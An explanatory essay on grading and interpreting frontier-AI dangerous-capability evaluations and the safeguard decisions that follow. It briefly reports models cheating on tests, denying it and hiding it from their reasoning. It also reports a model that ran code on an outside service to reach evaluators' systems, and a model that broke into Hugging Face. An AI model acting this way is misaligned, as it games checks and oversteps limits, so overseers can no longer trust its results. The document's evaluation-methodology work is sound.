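When an answer has a definite form, such as a hidden string or a working program, a program can grade it cheaply and consistently. But the program can only check what its author thought of. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Because the scaffold changed too, the 53-point gain may not be due entirely to the grading fixes.

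A faulty check can also favor one model over another. Some of METR's tasks told the model to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so a model that stopped at the target as instructed failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass. In a case from Anthropic, Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

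### Experts and LLM judges

A laboratory protocol has no hidden string to check, so evaluators usually grade it with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each part is worth. Experts can apply a rubric with judgment, but their time is expensive and they don't always agree. Evaluators therefore often give the rubric to an LLM judge.

RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how well LLMs grade answers to biology questions. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found in preliminary tests that an LLM judge matched human experts, but wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, then compared five judges on answers to 48 specialist biology questions. They treated the average of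 grades from three biologists with doctorates as correct.

The figures below show how far each judge's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scoring scale. In the first column, the judge received the experts' rubric in a single prompt. In the second, software had rewritten the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

| Judge | Rubric in one prompt | Prompt rewritten by software |
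|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| Non-expert people | 18.7% | not tested |

With the plain rubric, the choice of judge could more than double the error. The choice of prompt could do the same. GPT-4o went from one of the best judges to the worst when its prompt changed, probably because the software that rewrote the prompt had fitted it too closely to the artificial examples. Haiku's error fell to 15.5% when it graded one rubric item at a time, but GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the whole rubric at once.

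GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the non-experts, but with only three non-experts, its advantage was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis. The judge models are old, and newer ones are probably better. But the answers they graded came from Mistral-7B, a small and weak model, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

The average error also doesn't show whether a judge's scores tend to be too high or too low. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in the model's average score, but a judge that consistently gives higher ratings than experts do, like the one in FUSE, raises that average.

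A judge can give the same verdicts when it grades the same answers twice and still be biased, so this common check isn't enough. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows this with about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, mostly about which of two answers was better. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it repeated the test, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also very consistent and had a smaller but still severe bias of the same kind. This bias can't arise when a judge grades one answer at a time, as it usually does in capability tests, but the judge can still consistently give too much credit to a protocol that wouldn't work.

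Raw agreement with human graders can mislead too, especially when success is rare. If experts pass 10% of answers, a judge that fails every answer will agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. For the judge that fails everything, both are 90%, so kappa is zero. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, had a kappa of only about 0.48. (Chance may not explain that whole gap, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.)

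A judge that does well on one kind of material may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the human verdicts mostly reflect preference, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they reflect correctness. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge on virology material before relying on it to grade virology answers.

Even the layout of an answer can affect its grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) altered answers in ways that should not have changed the score. On two of the three benchmarks tested this way, extra spaces, blank lines and indentation affected the judges' grades more than paraphrasing did. Judges were more consistent when they gave a yes-or-no verdict than a score from one to six. The study also edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the records violated the rubric, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded only 11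 of them correctly. Each test used only 10 to 16 examples, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If evaluators know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. If the true success rate is *p*, then

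$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term is the real successes the grader passes, and the second is the failures it passes by mistake. Suppose the true success rate *p* is 10% and both sensitivity and specificity are 90%. Out of 100 attempts, ten succeed, and the grader passes nine of them. It also passes nine of the 90 failures. The observed rate is 18%, nearly double the true rate, and half of the passed attempts are failures.

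*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imperfect judge makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a model that never succeeds scores 10%, one that succeeds half the time scores 50%, and one that always succeeds scores 90%.

How much this matters therefore depends on the threshold. With this judge, a model would cross a 40% threshold at a true success rate of 37.5%, which is a small error, but it would cross a 15% threshold at a true rate of about 6%. Thresholds for very dangerous abilities may well be low, since even rare success could be serious.

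Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. Consider a model that can't do a task and a judge that has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each attempt. If the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. A team therefore needs a much more accurate judge to report pass@10 than to report pass@1.

Lee and colleagues recommend turning the formula around:

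$$\hat p = \frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, which recovers the true rate of 10%. Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people grade a sample of the same answers, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the sample contains 50 real failures and the judge passed five. The estimated specificity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate of false passes runs from about 3% to 22%. Even if the team knew the sensitivity exactly, an observed rate of 18% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to 17%. More human grading would narrow that range, but more attempts by the model would not.

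The correction can also fail if the team measures the judge's accuracy on one model's answers and uses it to correct another model's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology exam questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A judge that guesses at random would get zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. When Fiedler used one model's figures to correct both scores, the comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more capable than an old one therefore needs human grades for answers from both.

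### Partial credit

Graders also have to decide what to do with an attempt that gets part of the way. The choice can reverse the ranking of two models, as in this invented example with four tasks of five steps each:

| | Steps completed on the four tasks | Tasks fully solved | Average share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0% | 80% |

Model A scores higher than Model B under all-or-nothing grading but lower when the team gives partial credit. If the threshold is 40%, Model A crosses it under both methods, while Model B crosses it only with partial credit.

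All-or-nothing grading fits scenarios where the model works alone, because an attack that stops one step short has failed. Partial credit fits better when a skilled person can supply the missing step, and that person might prefer Model B. Partial credit also gives earlier warning. On AISI's simulated corporate network, counting completed steps showed progress before any model could finish the attack.

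Partial credit can also exaggerate how useful an answer is. Suppose a laboratory protocol has ten steps, and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. Its average partial score is 90%, but it gets all ten steps right only 35% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the experiment and the user can't find it, 35% is closer to the user's chance of success. A rubric can address this by requiring the critical steps, though experts then have to agree on which steps are critical.

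Rubrics that award points for each item tend to favor long answers, which have more chances to include the right things. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench by deducting points for responses longer than 2,000 characters and adding points for shorter ones. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 before this adjustment (64.2 vs. 63.1) but lower after it (50.9 vs. 57.7). *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discussed later, contains further reversals caused by grading.

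The same problem could affect a biology test, where a long answer might earn full marks for listing the right method among several wrong ones.

### Broken tasks, unreadable answers and exclusions

Before calculating a score, evaluators have to decide which tasks and attempts to count. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability. Repeated failure is a sensible reason to inspect a task but not enough to remove it, because dangerous-capability evaluations deliberately include tasks that current models can't do. Removing every task with no successes would raise the score even if the tasks were sound. Running a reference solution is a better test, because if a known working answer passes the grader, the task is at least solvable.

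Removing tasks that really are broken can still change the outcome. The imaginary model from the first section averaged 30% over 40 practice networks and never got into 20 of them. If ten of those 20 were impossible, removing them would raise its average to 40%, which is exactly the threshold.

Whether corrections raise or lower the score also depends on which results the team inspects. Staff who inspect only failures will find answers that the grader wrongly rejected and tasks that no one could solve, so nearly every correction will raise the score. Corrections will lower it if staff inspect only successes, because the problems they find there will be cheating and leaked answers. Inspecting a random sample of both avoids this bias.

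Sometimes the grader can't read an answer, perhaps because the model wrote a paragraph where the program expected a number. An LLM judge can cause the same problem by giving its verdict in the wrong format. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 60 are right, 100 are wrong and 40 are unreadable. The model scores 30% if the unreadable answers count as wrong and 37.5% if the team leaves them out. If someone reads the 40 and finds that 30 were right, the score is 45%.

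Readers can't work out the effect of such a rule unless the evaluator reports how many answers it applied to. One experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) supported only limited conclusions because records of which outputs had been readable were missing.

Excluding an attempt is safest when something unrelated to the model or the task interrupted it, such as a power cut. It is riskier when the interruption is related to difficulty. Hard tasks tend to produce long attempts, which are more likely to hit a time limit or crash a server, so excluding crashed attempts can make a test easier without anyone noticing.

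### Reading the transcripts

A score of 30% looks the same whether the other 70% of attempts failed because the model lacked skill, the model refused, or a tool was broken. The transcript can show which of these happened, because it is the full record of an attempt, including the model's commands, the results and any visible reasoning. AISI researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found both refusals and tool faults.

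Transcripts are also the main way to find cheating. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model searched the transcripts of cyber tests for actions that broke the rules. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by using cheating that people had already identified. AISI staff also read transcripts before publishing a capability result, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

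Asking the model is much less reliable. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

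AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol has the same limitation, since even under the strict rule, any successful cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as an honest success.

One of AISI's cyber tasks was misconfigured and impossible to solve. The model kept trying to get around the problem and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A table of results would have shown this run as an ordinary failure.

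## From test scores to a decision about safeguards

After scoring the model's attempts, a developer has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The developer's thresholds describe real-world effects, such as a beginner making a known biological weapon, which nobody can safely test. A score on laboratory questions or practice networks is only indirect evidence about those effects, so people at the company have to judge how much it proves.

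### How three developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. It is limited to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of risk. In biology, a High model can help a novice create a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human involvement.

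A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security while OpenAI is developing it. In self-improvement, a High rating requires only the tighter security. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, and under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

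Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company rewrote it in February 2026 as version 3.0 and had reached version 3.3 by late May. Earlier versions required a fixed set of security and deployment safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that crossed certain thresholds. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models.

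Small changes in wording can move a threshold even when the model stays the same. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that compresses two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.0 left it unclear whether AI had to double the overall rate of progress or only researchers' productivity, according to the list of revisions in Anthropic (2026). Version 3.1 specified the overall rate. That is probably harder to double, because research also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers work twice as fast. Evidence that staff had become twice as productive would have been enough to meet the threshold only under the productivity reading.

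Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes Google can foresee. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower "Tracked" levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google has to judge that security is adequate and, before an external release, that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider, among other things, whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since another such model would add less risk.

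Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

In the same document, Google assumes that people trying to misuse its models may work harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so it needs conservative tests for misuse. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google itself into using its models for AI research, so for that threshold it may look at how much its own research has sped up. This avoids some of the problems with artificial tasks.

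### Which tests and which experts

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra could help a novice create a biological threat. It reasoned that a major obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, and chose four tests of troubleshooting. These are the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
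|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crosses two of the four thresholds if refusals count as wrong answers and three if they count as right. OpenAI counted them as right, as it had for earlier models, so that refusals wouldn't hide what Astra could do. It calls the result a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI's figures are equivalent to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers out of 60. SecureBio's rule would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

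OpenAI treated Astra as High after finding three of the four results above their thresholds. But it is considering dropping the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may have become too easy for current models. Without those two tests, Astra would be above one threshold and below the other, however OpenAI counted refusals. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, so a split result could support either decision.

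OpenAI's earlier model o3 had also fallen short only on ProtocolQA, yet OpenAI judged it below High. The sets of tests weren't identical, and OpenAI had learned more about its models between the two decisions. Still, OpenAI clearly didn't base either decision only on the number of thresholds crossed.

The thresholds also depend on which human score OpenAI uses as the baseline. For three of these tests it is the 80th percentile, which only the top fifth of experts exceed. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology test, so using that average as the baseline would have lowered the threshold by about nine points. Only 19 scientists took ProtocolQA and 12 took TroubleshootingBench, so a few people near the top determine where those two thresholds fall.

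For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI instead takes the experts' most common answer to each question and scores those answers as if they came from one person. A consensus usually scores higher than a typical member of the group. If five experts each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right 68% of the time. So the 80% threshold is probably harder to reach than the average expert's score would have been.

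None of these baselines comes from novices, although the High threshold is about helping novices. A model that beats experts at troubleshooting on paper could act as an expert adviser, but a novice might not notice what had gone wrong or be able to describe it to the model. OpenAI acknowledges that studies of people working in a real laboratory may change its conclusion.

For the Critical level, OpenAI replaced two of its three biology tests and added three new ones. It had difficulty setting thresholds for the new tests and chose preliminary ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how small mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

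One of the retired tests was flawed because some unfinished versions of the model inferred from the phrase "single_true" in its settings that each question had only one correct answer. But replacing the tests didn't affect the rating, since Astra was below the threshold on all four current tests and both retired ones.

### People with and without the model

A more direct way to measure how much a model helps novices is to give some people access to it and compare them with a control group without it. Anthropic ran a trial like this for its Claude Opus 4 system card (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic divided the second score by the first to get an uplift of 2.53 times.

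Anthropic's modelling suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift was just below the lower figure. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, and the group using Opus 4 had scored the same, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times.

The average for the control group, who never used the model, had a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. If the true average were 12%, the uplift would be more than five times, and if it were 38%, the uplift would be less than 1.7 times. This uncertainty alone was enough to move the result from clearly acceptable to clearly worrying.

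The control score also limits how high the ratio can go. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with a control group at 25%, uplift can't exceed four times, and even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have fallen short of the five-times mark. Reporting the difference instead (38 points here) avoids this limit but makes a rise from 1% to 5% look trivial, though it could mean five times as many successful attacks. It makes sense to report both groups' scores so readers can calculate either measure.

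Developers also have to decide which tools the control group may use. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A control group using today's internet might get help from other AI models, which would raise its score and make the new model's uplift look smaller. Comparing against today's internet shows how much risk one more model adds, but it could make every model in a series look acceptable while the total help available to a novice kept growing.

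### Margins for error

A developer can compare the threshold with its best estimate of the score or with the top of the confidence interval. The imaginary team from the first section had an average success rate of 30% on 40 practice networks and a threshold of 40%. If the networks are a random sample of the targets the team cares about, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the team can't rule out a true rate above it.

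Astra's one result below the High threshold in biology has the same problem. Astra scored 45.4% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions, but the interval around that score could extend to 55%, just over the 54% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from 19 people. A team that required strong evidence of inability on every test might not have found it on any of the four.

The 45.4% counts refusals as right answers, so it allows for the most that refusals could have lowered the score. A better prompt or scaffold might still raise the score, so 45.4% is not an upper bound on what Astra can do.

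Developers also need a margin for time, because a model can improve between assessments. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for this purpose. When a model reaches one, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level. If it still seems far away and the risk seems acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. That could be the right response if the alert came too early, but it also means changing a threshold after seeing the result. Readers would need to know the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

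Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further increases in the scale of its models. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Some of its evaluations had also omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Even so, a margin based on a low score may be smaller than it appears, because incomplete elicitation by the testers may account for part of it.

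### When results conflict

In OpenAI's framework, a model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Hardened systems have extra defences that make flaws harder to exploit. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how hardened they have to be.

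OpenAI's experts gave Astra two targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but couldn't offer ideas or direction. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

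Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The different set-ups may explain some of the disagreement. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. "Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also refer to different levels of protection.

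OpenAI gave more weight to the successes, which is sensible when a failure might only reflect the test conditions. But a stricter reader of the definition could argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and that OpenAI should have tested more systems before calling the model Critical. That reading would have delayed the rating even though the model could already break into both.

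The benchmark results were inconclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this result is stronger evidence of general skill than the perfect score.

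### Deciding without proof

Developers sometimes apply safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology while acknowledging in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by that December, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk.

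A simple calculation shows when this kind of precaution makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed. Applying safeguards has the lower expected cost if

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the loss is 19 times the cost, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 5%. The real values are very hard to estimate, but for harms as large as those in OpenAI's definition, *L* could be far greater than *C*. A developer could then reasonably apply safeguards to a model that probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

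OpenAI took precautions with Astra before confirming that the model had Critical cyber ability. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of evaluations and the views of experts. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, initially to a limited set of organisations.

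Some of the delays around that time had a cause other than Astra's test results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, and it held back a larger training run until August 28.

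It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It stopped the work that lacked the new controls and continued smaller-scale work that had them. This is consistent with the framework if the August security requirements count as the required specification of safeguards. Someone who expected all development to stop first would disagree. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured, written argument about risk before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the rules for this requirement.

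Anthropic took a different approach to its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

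Then in November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 filing (a document companies submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public) that it had met the current threshold. It cited the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not anything it had observed in current models. This was consistent with the policy, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

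These decisions were made under different kinds of uncertainty. For GPT-5 and for Astra in August, OpenAI was unsure what an existing model could do, and more testing could reduce that uncertainty, as it did for Astra. Anthropic was making a forecast, which testing today's model with a better scaffold or a larger token budget could inform but not confirm. A forecast gives a developer more time to prepare, but outsiders can check less of it because its accuracy depends on plans and internal data they may never see.

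### When a different score would change the decision

A change in a score matters most if it moves the model across a threshold, the developer relies on that score, and the safeguards aren't already in place. In AISI's illustration, a larger token budget raises a success rate from 5% to 30%. That increase could change the decision about safeguards if the threshold is 20%, but it probably wouldn't if the threshold is 60% or the developer has already applied the safeguards.

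The score could have mattered a great deal for OpenAI's gpt-oss, because OpenAI couldn't add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded. A few more points on ProtocolQA might have changed the decision to release the model.

Astra's biology scores mattered much less because OpenAI already had High-level safeguards for biology from earlier models and would probably have kept them whether Astra crossed two thresholds or three. Only a Critical rating would have required more. Astra would have needed to go from 0.40 to 0.60 on the protein test, a much larger gain than its 0.10 improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

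A score can also matter less because of a rating in another area. Astra scored 78% on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which was below the threshold for High in self-improvement. Two months later, OpenAI rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in that area, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A better scaffold might have brought the first Astra to High as well. But under the 2025 framework, a High rating in self-improvement requires tighter security, which Astra already had because of its cyber rating.

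Evaluators sometimes stop relying on a score because it is unstable, as METR did with its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of how to grade rule-breaking then had little effect on METR's conclusion, but only because METR had found out how much that choice changed the score.

A precautionary approach to safeguards changes which evaluation errors matter. Suppose a developer applies safeguards whenever it puts the probability of a dangerous ability above 5%. An evaluation choice that moves its estimate from 40% to 70% doesn't change the decision, but one that moves it from 10% to 3% removes the safeguards. The choices that most need checking are therefore those that could make a model look clearly safe, such as using a weak scaffold or testing a version that refuses. If a developer instead waits for proof of danger, more choices need checking, because any choice that leaves the evidence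 inconclusive also leaves the model without safeguards.

### Incentives in both directions

A developer can save a lot of money and time if its model stays below a threshold. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It also reports that the new security requirements have imposed great cost and delays on its research. Safeguards affect customers too. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

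High scores, on the other hand, help to sell a model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 100% on ExploitBench alongside the model's results in mathematics and reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI warns that its ExploitBench results may be inflated because the model could have seen the flaws before. A developer can act on both incentives by advertising a strong score on a public benchmark while arguing that a separate set of tests puts the model below a threshold.

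These incentives give developers a reason to pick tests or settings that produce a particular rating, and the flexibility in testing lets them do so. But neither is evidence that anyone has, and none of the decisions described here shows it. Anthropic's missing elicitation techniques in 2024 would have tended to lower its scores, but the company disclosed the omission and nothing suggests it was deliberate. OpenAI made a higher rating more likely by counting refusals as right answers and by continuing to test Astra against the official browser after the first attempt turned out to be flawed.

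Outsiders would find selection hard to detect. Even METR, which reviewed the gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement, couldn't check how close the model had come to OpenAI's biology thresholds, because OpenAI hadn't shared them. Bias also doesn't need to be deliberate, as Gelman and Loken argued about research in general.

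## A multiverse analysis of one model's results

Developers could make selective reporting easier to spot by publishing the results of every reasonable specification instead of one or two. Steegen and colleagues proposed a method for this in psychology, multiverse analysis, in a 2016 critique of a study that linked women's political attitudes to their fertility and relationship status. According to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, Steegen and colleagues used the original researchers' other publications to work out how those researchers might have handled the data differently, and presented between 120 and 210 specifications. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, added the specification curve in 2020.

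Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a frontier model's dangerous-capability test results, so the worked example below is invented. Studies of related questions, however, show how the method works on real data.

### A worked example

A team first defines the quantity it wants to measure and the attacker it has in mind. Suppose the quantity is the share of 50 hacking tasks that a model solves, with one attempt at each. The attacker is a criminal group that can use the model but can't retrain it, and the team doesn't know how much the group would spend. A score of 30% would call for stronger safeguards.

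The team then lists the defensible options for each choice. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), suggests asking whether a specification would pass peer review if it were the only one the researchers had used. The guide applies this test to whole specifications as well as single options, because two sensible options can make a bad combination. For example, a scaffold that never summarises old material may be fine for short attempts, but in a very long attempt the conversation would become too long for the model to read.

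The team settles on four choices and writes them down before running anything. The base specification scores 10%, and the other options change the score as follows:

- A token budget of 10 million instead of 2 million adds 8 points, and 50 million adds 16.
- A scaffold tuned for hacking adds 8 points.
- Lenient grading, which accepts break-ins by routes the task's designers hadn't intended, adds 6 points.
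- A tuned prompt adds 4 points.

Three budgets and two options for each of the other choices make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. The team runs all of them and gets these scores, with those that reach the threshold in bold:

| Scaffold | Grading | Prompt | 2 million tokens | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Strict | Basic | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| General | Strict | Tuned | 14% | 22% | **30%** |
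| General | Lenient | Basic | 16% | 24% | **32%** |
| Tuned | Strict | Basic | 18% | 26% | **34%** |
| General | Lenient | Tuned | 20% | 28% | **36%** |
| Tuned | Strict | Tuned | 22% | **30%** | **38%** |
| Tuned | Lenient | Basic | 24% | **32%** | **40%** |
| Tuned | Lenient | Tuned | 28% | **36%** | **44%** |

A specification curve would show the 24 scores rising from 10% to 44%, with a median of 27%. Below the scores, the marks for the smallest budget would cluster on the left and those for the largest on the right, while the marks for the two prompts would spread across most of the plot.

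The next step is to work out how much of the variation comes from each choice. Every option appears equally often with every other option, and the effects simply add up, so the variance of the scores splits into four separate parts. A choice between two options that differ by *d* points contributes *d*<sup>2</sup>/4, which gives 16 for the scaffold, 9 for grading and 4 for the prompt. The three budgets contribute

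$$\frac{(0-8)^2+(8-8)^2+(16-8)^2}{3}\approx 42.7$$

The total is 71.7. The budget therefore accounts for 60% of the variance, the scaffold for 22%, grading for 13% and the prompt for 6% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

Finally, the team reports the share of specifications that reach the threshold, which is 10 of 24, or 42%. The breakdown by budget is more useful. None of the eight specifications with 2 million tokens reach the threshold, compared with three of eight with 10 million and seven of eight with 50 million. Someone who thinks the criminals could afford 50 million tokens per task should therefore expect the model to cross the threshold almost regardless of the other choices. (METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol were in effect a tiny multiverse, with three options for one grading choice.)

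The example leaves out random variation. In a real test with one attempt at each of 50 tasks, it could add nearly 40 to the variance, more than the scaffold, grading and prompt contribute together. A team that wants to detect a four-point effect from a prompt needs more tasks or more attempts at each.

### One model, 28 scores

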